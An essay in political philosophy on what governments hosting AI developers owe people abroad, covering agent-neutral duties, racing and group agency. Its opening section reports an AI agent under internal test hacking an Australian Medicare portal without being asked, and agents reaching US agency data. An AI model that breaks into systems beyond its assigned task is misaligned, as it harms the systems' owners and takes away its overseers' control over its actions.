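# What governments owe people abroad when they make policy on transformative AI

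## How one country's AI policy reaches people abroad

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies in a handful of countries are trying to build it under those countries' laws, but most of the people it would affect are neither citizens nor residents there. Those governments are therefore making choices for people who cannot vote them out. Political philosophers have long debated whether governments owe anything to such people when discussing pollution, trade and war, and AI is a new case. A fairly minor incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates most of the issues.

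### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased model as an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

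The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and the portal contained no individual medical or financial records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but he was bothered that nobody had asked the agent to break in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the case as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

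OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. The company told the Australian government about four weeks later, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. ITPro reported that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email about a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. By Information Age's count, the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only nine days after the email. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese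 made the breach public two days later, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his evidence to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney by apologising. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He added that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere.

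There is no public sign that the US government knew of the Australian breach before Canberra announced it, or that it took any step on Australia's behalf afterwards. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 25 September, in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, that OpenAI's agents had also reached data at two US agencies and tried to hack the website of a third.

Australia has since gone further. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that on 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid government review. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (a system acting against its developer's intentions), and a new regulator will be able to evaluate models and impose penalties. The government plans to put the legislation to parliament in 2027. Știrile ProTV's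 *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes one of the 18 recommendations, a separate criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

Whether OpenAI broke any existing law is less settled than some coverage suggests. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states flatly that the agent broke none, but HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this claim deserves some caution. The article also reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they have not determined whether one occurred. Australian law does prohibit computer intrusion. The difficulty seems to be intent, since the intruder was a program and its owner denies intending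 the intrusion.

### Who hosts the developers, and what a host can do

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, comes from very few places. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe. Computing power is at least as concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) put the American share of the capacity in its dataset at about 75 per cent and China's at 15, though the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's machines. The field moves fast and the exact shares will have shifted since, but the broad picture probably has not. China was still the rival President Trump named when he spoke in November 2026 of reaching superintelligence first.

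"Hosting" an AI company, however, can mean having its headquarters or having the computers it uses, and the two may be in different countries. The company answers to the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* mentions three data centres that Google plans for Finland, at a cost of US$15 billion, and a proposed site in Queensland with the American developer Anthropic as its main long-term tenant. Finland and Australia would have some control over the buildings and their power supply, but much less over what the companies train there.

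A government with AI developers on its territory can do roughly five things about them. It can fund them through research grants, contracts or cheap energy. It can license them, requiring permission to train or release a sufficiently powerful model. It can regulate how they work, for instance by setting security standards for internal tests. It can restrict exports, as the United States began to do with advanced AI chips bound for China in 2022. Or it can leave them alone. That policy also affects people abroad, because a system left untested at home is no safer when used in other countries.

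Governments have combined these options quite differently. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries at the United Nations, describes several of the combinations. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and rules for particular sectors. India has non-binding guidelines built on its existing laws, and Brazil has a risk-based bill before its Chamber of Deputies. The Trump administration wants one federal law in place of the state laws on AI, with existing agencies and no central AI authority. Oweke doubts that Congress will pass such a law soon.

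For most countries, he argues, accountability matters most at the point of deployment, because they have little say over how developers build the systems. That describes most of the world reasonably well, but it fits the Medicare case awkwardly. OpenAI was running an internal test and had not deployed the model in Australia or anywhere else. Even if Australia had refused to license the product or banned it from every government office, the agent would still have reached the portal. Australia's planned regulator is meant to oversee development as well as deployment, but its influence over an American company will depend on what that company has to lose in Australia. The US government, by contrast, can set rules for OpenAI's internal tests directly.

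### Four ways of being affected

"AI's global impact" covers at least four different things. They need separating because a policy can improve one and worsen another, and because it is far from obvious that they create the same duties.

The Medicare breach is an example of direct harm, the simplest kind, in which a particular system harms particular people or institutions. The harm was slight. Oweke gives more serious examples, such as cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients in poorer countries because its developers trained it on data from rich ones, and automated credibility checks in European asylum systems that could send people back to persecution. He gives no figures for either, and the asylum example describes a risk rather than a number of wrongful returns. In both cases, though, it is clear what the harm would be and who would suffer it.

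One country's AI policy can also expose people abroad to global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over very capable systems. Such a catastrophe may never happen, but if it did, it would affect people almost everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models could provide such help, but a few firms made the decision to release them, while a resulting pandemic would kill people in every country. In September 2026 the heads of some of the leading companies went to the United Nations and, according to KBIA, pleaded with it to regulate the technology somehow.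 They know more than most people about what they are building, but they also have commercial reasons to prefer some rules over others, so their testimony is useful but not decisive.

One country's AI policy can also affect incomes abroad, for better or worse. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that poorer countries could lose. Many of them have grown by selling labour-intensive goods and services to richer ones. If AI can do the work of an offshore call centre more cheaply, the client brings the work home and automates it. The poorer country's export income falls, and so do its terms of trade (the prices of what it sells relative to what it buys). Most of the productivity gain goes to the countries that own the systems and have the infrastructure to use them. This is a forecast, made in December 2024, about systems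 five to ten years off.

The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns rich countries. In November President Trump threatened American companies with "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres abroad, and said he would not allow Google's project in Finland. He did not explain how the tax would work, so its potential cost to Finland or Australia is unknown. But the episode shows that one government's AI policy can put billions of dollars of another country's expected investment in doubt within an afternoon.

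Power between states can shift independently of money. If Anthropic's data centre in Queensland goes ahead, Australia will get the investment but will also depend more heavily on a company that answers to the US government. After Trump's announcement, Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society (the publisher of Information Age), said, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." Marles thought Australia had more leverage than that, because American firms have their own reasons not to keep all their infrastructure in one country.

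A more direct example came the same month, when the American ambassador objected to an Australian bill that would require online services, including AI chatbots, to build safety into their products or face fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. According to The Straits Times' *US criticises Australia social media law as harming free speech*, the ambassador said the bill would limit free speech and unfairly burden American companies. The Australian minister said she would not back down, but Australia is a wealthy ally, and a poorer country might find it much harder to resist such pressure. Abungu and colleagues stress that many such countries already have little bargaining power, and expect further economic decline to reduce it.

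### Kinds of duty

When people say that OpenAI *ought* to have told Canberra sooner, they may mean that it had a moral duty, that it had a legal duty, or merely that telling would have been prudent. A moral duty applies whether or not any law requires it, and Kwon's apology used moral language ("We should have handled our responsibilities better"). A legal duty comes from a statute, treaty or other source of law. By the companies' own account, there was none here. CNA reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they had been free to decide whether to notify. A prudent policy serves the interests of whoever adopts it, and a company that wants Australian customers hurts itself by appearing to hide things.

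Moral duty, legal duty and prudence can all be reasons for the same act, but they can diverge when incentives change. If silence about the breach had been safe and profitable, it would have been prudent, but any moral duty to disclose would have remained. Similarly, Washington might make American firms report their foreign breaches because it owes this to foreigners, because a treaty obliges it to, or because it wants allies to keep buying American AI. The last reason works tolerably well for Australia, whose prime minister can get Altman on the phone, but it is little help to a country with a small market and nothing that Washington needs.

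We owe *general* moral duties to people simply as people, and *special* duties because of some relationship, such as that between parent and child, promisor and promisee, or fellow citizens. If the US government must protect Americans' census records because the people in them are Americans, that duty is special. If its duty not to wreck Australia's health statistics would apply equally to Bolivia's, that duty is general. Governments can also have special duties to people abroad, created by a treaty between allies or, on most views, by having wronged those people in the past.

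The other division is between duties not to harm and duties to help. Most people think the duty not to steal a neighbour's ladder is much stricter than any duty to lend him yours. Many philosophers deny that rich states owe extensive help to people abroad, but hardly any of them conclude that a state may therefore injure those people when it is convenient.

So it matters whether each effect is a matter of harm or of help, and only some are easy to classify. Breaking into a foreign portal looks like harm, and passing on the benefits of medical AI looks like help. The offshore call centre is harder because its workers lose their income, yet on the usual view nobody has taken anything that was theirs, since the client was free to leave. Catastrophic risk is hard for a different reason: the people exposed to it may never be injured.

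OpenAI's agent, not the US government, entered the Medicare portal, but a government that fails to restrain a private company may do more than fail to help the company's victims. If it funds the company, or presses other countries to relax the rules they would apply to it, it contributes to what the company does. Even a government that does neither is usually the only one with direct authority over the company's laboratories, and international lawyers have long debated when a state is responsible for private activities on its territory. Calling the duty one of preventing harm also leaves its aim unsettled. Washington might have to answer only for harm that starts within its jurisdiction, or it might share with every other government the aim of reducing harm from AI, whoever causes it. Philosophers would call the second kind of duty agent-neutral.

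## What an agent-neutral duty is

An agent-neutral duty, such as reducing harm from AI whoever causes it, gives the same aim to everyone who has it. A duty to protect your own citizens is agent-relative, because it requires the American government to protect Americans and the Australian government to protect Australians. Philosophers have defined "agent-neutral" in several ways, and some of the duties that matter most for AI policy are agent-neutral under some definitions but not others.

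### Nagel's formula

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel introduced the distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he called the two kinds of reason "objective" and "subjective". He was defining reasons for action in general, and duties are one important kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, he thought every reason fitted a single formula, roughly this:

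*For every person p and every event A: if R is true of A, then p has some reason to promote A.*

R is the feature of the event that makes it worth promoting. Suppose phoning a friend would cheer her up. If all that matters is that someone is happier, then R is "A will make someone happy", and you would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. If it matters that she is your friend, then R is "A will make p's friend happy". Nagel called the p inside R a free-agent variable, because it refers to whoever has the reason. (It is free only within R, since the opening words "for every person p" govern the whole formula.) A reason is agent-relative if its R contains this variable and agent-neutral if it does not.

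The formula works for governments if states replace persons and policies replace events:

*For every state p and every policy A: if A protects people, then p has reason to promote A.*

*For every state p and every policy A: if A protects p's own citizens, then p has reason to promote A.*

An American rule that companies must cut their test agents off from the open internet might have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal. The first principle makes the protection such a rule would give Australians a reason for the US government to adopt it, and equally a reason for the Australian or Bolivian government to press for it. The second principle makes that protection a reason for the Australian government only, so the US government would need to find some Americans whom the rule would protect.

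Nagel counted doing something as a trivial way of promoting it, so "promote" in his formula covers both adopting a policy and helping others to adopt it. Christine Korsgaard, one of his best-known critics, objected that by treating every reason as a reason to promote something, he had started from consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are.

Nagel later defined the term without symbols, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). A reason is agent-neutral if one can state its general form without "an essential reference to the person who has it". By 1979, in the lectures printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), he had already replaced "objective" and "subjective" with "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative", which he took from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In an example from those lectures, Smith and Jones have opposed interests.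 If everyone has reason to want what is in his own interest, Jones has a reason to want something that is good for him and bad for Smith, and Smith has the same reason to want it not to happen. If everyone has reason to want less wretchedness in the world, Smith and Jones have reason to want the same thing.

None of this shows that agent-neutral reasons exist. In 1970 Nagel tried to prove that all reasons are agent-neutral, but later abandoned the argument in response to objections from Nicholas Sturgeon. His case in the 1979 lectures is more modest and harder to resist. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man sees why his own pain is a reason for him to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain is a reason for the neighbour to take one, but he asks why the neighbour's pain should give *him* any reason to want the neighbour treated. Nagel thinks the question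 is crazy, because pain is awful and the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own.

He admits that he finds this self-evident and so has little argument for it. The example doesn't depend on the neighbour's nationality, which makes it relevant to people abroad. But it shows only that there is a reason to want someone's pain to stop. It doesn't show that anyone has a duty to stop it, or that such a duty would outweigh a government's duties to its own citizens.

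### Common aims, pronouns and prohibitions

Parfit's definition in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) applies primarily to whole moral theories. A theory is agent-neutral if it gives all agents "common moral aims" and agent-relative if it gives different agents different ones. Parfit added that two agents can share an aim even if only one of them can act in a certain way to further it, and so only that one has reason to do so. This qualification is very important for states. The United States can set rules for OpenAI's laboratories and Bolivia cannot, but they may still share the aim that those laboratories harm nobody. In *Personal and omnipersonal duties* (2016), Parfit called duties that give everyone common aims "omnipersonal".

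In 1987, Philip Pettit considered the reason itself, not the general principle behind it. On his version, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it, for example that *he* promised or that it would help *his* children.

Buckland (2019), in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction*, contrasts two easy cases, an egoist who eats healthily because it benefits him and a utilitarian who gives to charity because it raises total welfare. Any definition should classify the egoist's reason as agent-relative and the utilitarian's as agent-neutral. Nagel, Parfit and Pettit all intend their definitions to do this, but each definition conflicts with at least one view of what reasons are.

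Pettit's version has trouble if reasons are facts. An American official says, "This rule protects our citizens." A Bolivian diplomat can report the same fact without any pronoun, as "This rule protects Americans." If the fact is the reason, the official's reason looks agent-neutral, and so would every other reason. Nagel's formula avoids this problem because it classifies a reason by the principle behind it, which could be "states should protect Americans" or "states should protect their own citizens". However, his formula assumes that what counts as a reason in one case counts in every case, which philosophers known as particularists deny. They say that an act's giving someone pleasure is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps no reason at all if the pleasure is sadistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an exception to the formula, so that R gives p a reason unless something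 else about the situation explains why it doesn't.

The definitions also differ because philosophers have applied the distinction to different things. *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 2009) lists values, reasons, principles, theories, rules and predicates, and reports no consensus on which of these the distinction properly applies to. *The agent-relative/agent-neutral distinction* (Lerm 2013) argues that "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" are used for two separate distinctions, and that utilitarian reasons are neutral on one and relative on the other.

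Most of this need not trouble a government, but the treatment of prohibitions should. Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, compares two rules, that each agent must not kill innocent people and that each agent must minimise the killing of innocent people. The first gives Fred the aim that Fred doesn't kill and Hema the aim that Hema doesn't, so it is agent-relative. The second gives both of them the aim that as few innocent people as possible are killed, even if Fred has to kill one to achieve it. Hammerton's test is to write a rule in the form "each agent must [verb] that [...]" and see whether the second bracket has to mention the agent again. For AI, the two rules might read:

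*Each state must act such that [it causes no AI catastrophe].*

*Each state must bring it about, as far as it can, that [there are as few AI catastrophes as possible].*

Earlier philosophers wrote "ensure" into every rule, but Hammerton objects that not doing something is different from ensuring that one doesn't do it. If a would-be assassin's bullet misses because the president happens to turn his head, the assassin has not killed the president, but he hasn't ensured that he wouldn't kill him. Similarly, a government that gambles recklessly with AI and gets lucky has caused no catastrophe. A rule that only prohibits causing a catastrophe doesn't settle whether the government has wronged the people it endangered, which is a question about the ethics of risk.

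By contrast, a simple prohibition can be agent-neutral on the Stanford entry's repaired version of Nagel's account. The fact that an act would be a violent assault is a reason not to do it, and this principle can be stated without referring back to the person acting. Yet it gives nobody a reason to prevent assaults by others. The entry acknowledges that most philosophers class such prohibitions as agent-relative. The majority usage is more helpful for governments, since the practical question is whether they must do something about other countries' AI as well as their own. Parfit's test of common aims answers that question directly.

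### Neutral does not mean impartial

A duty is agent-neutral if it gives everyone who acts on it the same aim. This differs from impartiality, which concerns how an agent treats the people affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which someone is impartial in a certain respect, and towards a certain group, if it makes no difference to their conduct which members of the group benefit or suffer. Whether a government is impartial therefore depends on the respect and the group in question. When it distributes vaccines, it may be impartial among its own citizens but still put them ahead of everyone else.

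The two questions give four combinations. Each cell below has a duty and a policy that would fit it.

| | Impartial between citizens and people abroad | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-neutral** | Every state should reduce deaths from AI. *Each pays for safety tests wherever in the world they would save most lives.* | Every state should protect Americans from AI. *Australia and Bolivia, like the United States, put the security of American hospitals first.* |
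| **Agent-relative** | Each state should protect everyone from its own AI. *Each makes its own companies test their models for harm to anyone, at home or abroad.* | Each state should protect its own citizens from AI. *Each tests any model, domestic or foreign, before its own citizens may use it.* |

Hardly anyone outside America would accept the duty in the top right-hand cell, but it shows that an aim given to everyone can still be extremely biased. Hammerton gives a similar example, a rule that everyone must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader. The rule is agent-neutral because it gives all agents the same aim, but it is clearly not even-handed.

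Both duties in the right-hand column require the American government to protect Americans, in much the same way. A national AI strategy that promised only to "protect Americans" would therefore leave it unclear which principle it was based on. To find out, one would have to ask what its drafters thought Australia should do.

People tend to overlook the bottom left-hand cell. A government could give a Bolivian's life the same weight as an American's and still think it is responsible only for what its own companies do. On this view, Washington had a duty to keep OpenAI's agent out of Australia's portal but no duty to keep a Chinese company's agent out. Under an agent-neutral duty, Washington should aim to keep both agents out.

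Someone who cares equally about everybody might prefer the agent-relative rule. The entry on impartiality gives the example of rule consequentialism, the theory that people should follow whichever rules would do the most good if generally adopted. Everyone's interests count equally in choosing the rules, but the theory is agent-relative because each person must follow the rules herself, not maximise rule-following in general. Perhaps the world would be safest if each government supervised the developers it can inspect and left the others to their own governments. That is an empirical claim, and it is much weaker if one of the governments isn't doing its job.

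### Can anyone "owe" an agent-neutral duty?

People often say that powerful governments owe the world protection from AI. This is straightforward if it only means that they ought to provide it. But owing normally involves a directed duty, in which a debtor has to do something and wrongs a creditor by not doing it. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised in Sydney, it was reasonably clear who was apologising and to whom. An agent-neutral duty to reduce AI deaths seems to have no particular debtor or creditor.

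An agent-neutral duty is the same for every state. If states fail in it, an injured Australian has the same complaint against the United States, China and Fiji, which is close to having a complaint against nobody. A duty to minimise deaths also doesn't distinguish between the people who could be saved, whereas a debt is owed to a particular person. If you owe Ana fifty pounds, you can't clear the debt by giving Ben a hundred. A duty to minimise deaths could even require harming one person to save several, and it would be very odd to tell the victim that you owed her this.

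Korsgaard offers a more general reason for doubt. She argues that dividing values into agent-relative and agent-neutral is a poor way to explain why they have authority over us. On her account, values are intersubjective, meaning that they rest on the relations between people. She was not writing about governments, but her view suggests that if the US government owes Australians anything, the reason lies in its relation to them rather than in a worldwide total of deaths.

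A shared aim can give each agent a particular job. Everyone on a beach may have the aim that a drowning child survives, but the strong swimmer has to go in and the man with the phone has to call an ambulance. If the swimmer does nothing, we can blame her in particular. Parfit (1984) describes a way to divide such an aim among rich people who could give money. Under ordinary consequentialism, each should give the amount that would do the most good given what others will actually give. Since most rich people give very little, each should give almost everything. Under what Parfit calls Collective Consequentialism, each should give the amount that would be best if everyone gave on the same basis, as if there were an international income tax with higher rates for the richer. He suggests that for someone as rich as himself, this might be half of their income, or only a quarter.

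For AI, capacity would mean the ability to make systems safer, through authority over developers, technical skill or computing power. Any division by capacity would make particular governments responsible for the aim, with most of the burden falling on the United States and China and a small share on Bolivia.

This answers the first objection, but it makes the duty agent-relative by Parfit's own test, because "do your own share" refers back to the agent. Rule consequentialism is agent-relative for the same reason. A state that had done its share could then stop, even if another state had done nothing and people were going to die as a result. Parfit recognised the problem and warned that some versions of the collective theory require us to ignore what will in fact happen, in ways that may be disastrous. If the duty instead stays fully agent-neutral, each state has to make up for the others'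 failures, and the most conscientious government ends up with the largest burden.

Strictly speaking, a government can have an agent-neutral duty, and it owes people abroad its share of the work. That share is agent-relative, even though the aim that justifies it is agent-neutral. It is a further question whom the government owes this share to. If a catastrophe would reach everyone, it is fairly natural to say that the government owes its share to each person exposed, since each is less safe if the government fails to do it. This is less natural for smaller harms, because a government could do its full share and still leave some particular person unprotected.

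### Better us than them

The two kinds of duty can conflict sharply when a government is deciding whether to build dangerous AI itself. In an example with invented numbers, two states, A and B, could each build transformative AI. If A races to build it, A's system has a 6 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe and B's has a 3 per cent chance. If A abstains, B takes the lead and is less careful, and the chance that its system causes a catastrophe is 10 per cent. The example also assumes that at most one of the catastrophes can happen, because either would end the other project, so their probabilities can be added.

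| | Catastrophe from A's AI | Catastrophe from B's AI | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| A abstains and B takes the lead | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| A abstains and B slows down | 0% | 2% | 2% |

If A has an agent-neutral duty to minimise the chance of catastrophe, it should race, because the first two rows put the total risk at 9 per cent if it races and 10 per cent if it abstains. If A has an agent-relative duty not to cause a catastrophe itself, it should abstain, because that cuts its own chance of causing one from 6 per cent to zero. Abstaining raises B's chance of causing one by seven percentage points, but this duty covers only catastrophes that A causes.

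The agent-neutral reasoning here is the most respectable form of the "better us than them" argument, that somebody is going to build this and we should do it because we would build it more safely. It doesn't rely on national interest, since A's citizens count for no more than any other country's. A president who wants superintelligence first to make his country stronger is making a different argument. The agent-neutral reasoning may surprise people who assume that a government concerned for the whole world would be the more cautious one.

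Many people will still feel that A should not race. The usual test case in philosophy is whether you may commit one murder to prevent five. Common-sense morality forbids it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that many moral theorists treat such intuitions as key evidence, while some consequentialists think common sense is wrong here. A's ratio is much less favourable than one to five, because if the situation arose a hundred times, A would on average cause six catastrophes by racing and prevent seven.

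But the person murdered to save five others gains nothing from it, whereas a global catastrophe would hit much the same people whichever state caused it. When A races, everyone's chance of being caught in one falls from 10 per cent to 9. If A abstains to avoid causing a catastrophe itself, the people it declines to endanger are worse off. That seems to be a real point in favour of racing, although it leaves open whether A may expose people to the 6 per cent risk it would itself create without asking them.

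The argument is weaker in practice because it depends on a small difference between uncertain numbers. On the agent-neutral view, A should race only if its own risk is smaller than the amount by which racing reduces B's. Here A's risk is 6 per cent and the reduction is 7 percentage points, a difference of one point between figures that nobody can measure that accurately. If A's true risk is 8 per cent, it should not race. A also has a stake in the answer. Parfit observed that when we want to do something we tend to deceive ourselves about its effects, and that people who want someone dead find it easy to believe that the death would be for the best. He concluded that even by consequentialist standards we should be strongly disposed not to kill, and that this disposition should give way only when killing would make the outcome *very much* better. A government that wants the power and money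 that would come from leading in AI should probably distrust its own estimates in the same way, and a one-point difference is too small to meet Parfit's standard.

B may be doing the same calculation, too. If its officials believe that they are the careful ones, then they will conclude from the very same duty that B should race. Parfit (1979) argued that agent-relative theories can be self-defeating when everyone follows them, but a common aim is not enough to keep two governments out of a race if they disagree about who is more dangerous. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a duty to maximise *expected* happiness arguably counts as agent-relative for this sort of reason, since the expectations are each agent's own.)

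Suppose that B has been hurrying mainly because A was. If A abstains, B has time for more testing, and its risk falls to 2 per cent, as in the last row of the table. Abstaining then cuts the total risk from 9 per cent to 2 and A's own contribution from 6 to zero, so both duties now require restraint. The duties would agree even if B didn't slow down. With A's figures unchanged, abstaining is better on both counts as long as B's risk stays below 9 per cent, three times what it would be if A raced. Much of the disagreement between people who favour racing and people who favour restraint may therefore be about how the rival would respond, and have little to do with moral philosophy.

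A can also do more than choose between racing and abstaining. If it shares the aim of preventing catastrophes with every other state, it has a reason to reduce B's risk directly, by sharing safety techniques, paying for independent tests or negotiating limits that bind both sides. If A abstains and these measures lower B's risk from 10 per cent to 8, abstaining is better than racing, even though B keeps the lead. The agent-relative duty not to cause a catastrophe gives A no reason to take these measures, because B's AI is not A's. So a government that appeals to the agent-neutral duty to justify racing must also accept the duty's other requirements, including helping its rival.

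## Whether a state can hold an agent-neutral duty

The example of states A and B depends on the assumption that a government can aim to reduce AI catastrophes, whoever causes them. Many people would object that you or I might have such an aim, but a government works for its citizens and should not adopt aims that aren't theirs.

To show that a state can have an agent-neutral duty, one has to defend four claims:

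1. A state is an agent that can have duties.
2. Individual people have agent-neutral reasons to prevent mass death.
3. Those reasons can pass to a state that is able to act on them.
4. Nothing in a government's mandate cancels them.

The claim about individuals is easier to defend than the claims about states. A person might learn that a pandemic is about to kill a million Brazilians and see no reason to want it stopped, because he is neither Brazilian nor to blame. He would be making the same mistake as Nagel's hospital patient. If there are any agent-neutral reasons, the reason to prevent mass death must be one of them.

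### Whether states are agents

"Washington wants an agreement" may only be shorthand for what certain officials want, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs about the world, goals for how it should be, and the ability to act on those goals in light of its beliefs. A well-organised group can have all three, and its beliefs can differ from those of most of its members.

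Suppose three ministers must decide whether to halt the release of an AI model. They agree that they should halt it if and only if the model is dangerous and a halt is enforceable.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Is a halt enforceable? | Should we halt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

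If the ministers vote only on the last question, the release goes ahead, but the committee cannot coherently explain its decision, because most members think the model is dangerous and most think a halt is enforceable. If they vote on the two reasons instead and accept what follows, the committee halts the release, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for every combination of views. So a group that wants to act on consistent reasons must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, and it then makes sense to ask what the *group* thinks. List and Pettit add that we can hold such a group responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options and controls which one it takes.

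Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, applied similar tests to states in a 2001 article, asking whether a body has a way of making decisions, an identity that survives changes of membership, and a conception of itself as a unit. The United States passes easily, since each president inherits the treaties and debts of the last. Erskine doubted that every state passes, because some "quasi-states" have legal independence but governments too weak to carry out their decisions. We shouldn't expect as much of them. None of the governments that host the leading AI developers is that weak.

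A sceptic will say that all this shows only that committees need rules. On this view, states don't feel guilt, a state's "decision" is just what particular people did under particular procedures, and talk of the state's duties lets those people avoid responsibility. States are also much less unified than a committee of three. After the Medicare breach, staff at Services Australia knew about OpenAI's email for about a week before the Prime Minister's office did, and there may be no good answer to whether Australia knew about it during that week.

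These are reasons not to push the comparison with persons too far, but they weaken the argument less than they seem to. In *The Transfer of Duties*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016) give a detailed account of how states acquire duties, but they assume that a group with a shared decision-making procedure can have them. They concede that calling a state such a group is controversial, because its procedures often set people against each other and change in ad hoc ways. But they also hold that a group is nothing more than individuals arranged in a certain way. A sceptic could therefore rewrite most of their claims about the state's duty as claims about what presidents, legislators, inspectors and voters ought to do within that arrangement.

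A state's duties are harder to restate as duties of its officials when the officials change. In 2008 the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, apologised for the state's past policy of forcibly removing Aboriginal children from their families. The apology mattered because it came from Australia. A personal apology from Rudd would have been beside the point, since he had not removed the children.

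Collins and Lawford-Smith acknowledge that some philosophers think even an unorganised crowd can have duties. If those philosophers are right, humanity as a whole might already have a duty to prevent AI catastrophes, though it is hard to see who would act on it.

### How a person's duty becomes a state's

Collins and Lawford-Smith explain their "simple story" with an imaginary earthquake. It strikes a poor, isolated community of a hundred people and destroys everything that ten of them own. On most moral theories, each of the other ninety should do what they can for the victims, as long as the sacrifice is proportionate. But they are poor too, and none can help much alone.

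Tui, one of the ninety, can discharge her duty by transferring it to a group in four steps. First, she does what she can to bring about a group that is able to help, by founding one, joining one or reforming one she already belongs to. Second, she wills that the group help the victims on her behalf. Third, she tells the group so. Fourth, she does what she can to reach a reasonable belief that the group will help. She has then fulfilled her original duty, even if the group later fails to help them, although she may acquire a new duty when she finds out.

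The group now has a duty, but it can act only through people, so it assigns them roles. The ninety might set up a board of five that decides by consensus who will do what. One person houses two of the victims and another bakes ten loaves. Collins and Lawford-Smith call these people the group's constituents. Each must perform the assigned role and use it to get the group as a whole to do its duty. The baker may also have to urge the others on, or even do their jobs if they fail.

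Collins and Lawford-Smith think that Tui passes the justification for her duty to the group, rather than the duty itself. That justification is the good of helping the victims. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so the content of Tui's duty depends on her abilities. The same good gives the group a new duty, whose content depends on the group's much greater abilities. If the villagers passed on their own duties instead, the group would end up with ninety separate duties, each to do the little that one poor villager could have done.

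The same holds for AI. An American who worries about dangerous models can write to her senator, vote for a candidate who shares her concern or give money to a research institute. Her government has a duty to do things that no individual citizen can do, such as inspecting laboratories, setting conditions for internal tests and negotiating with Beijing. This duty isn't the sum of individual duties to do things like write to senators, even if two hundred million Americans share her concern. The government fulfils it by assigning roles to individuals, with inspectors reading the test logs, diplomats negotiating and taxpayers paying.

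Two of Collins and Lawford-Smith's examples help show whether this duty is still agent-neutral when it passes to the state. In one, New Zealand suddenly takes in every climate refugee from the Pacific islands. Other states would then no longer have a duty to admit those refugees, though they might owe New Zealand compensation. In the other, Australia has a duty to apologise to Aboriginal people, which Collins and Lawford-Smith call agent-relative because an apology from New Zealand would be worthless. A duty to prevent deaths from AI is more like the duty to the refugees. If Chinese engineers found a way to make every model in the world safe, the American government would have nothing left to do except perhaps help pay for the work.

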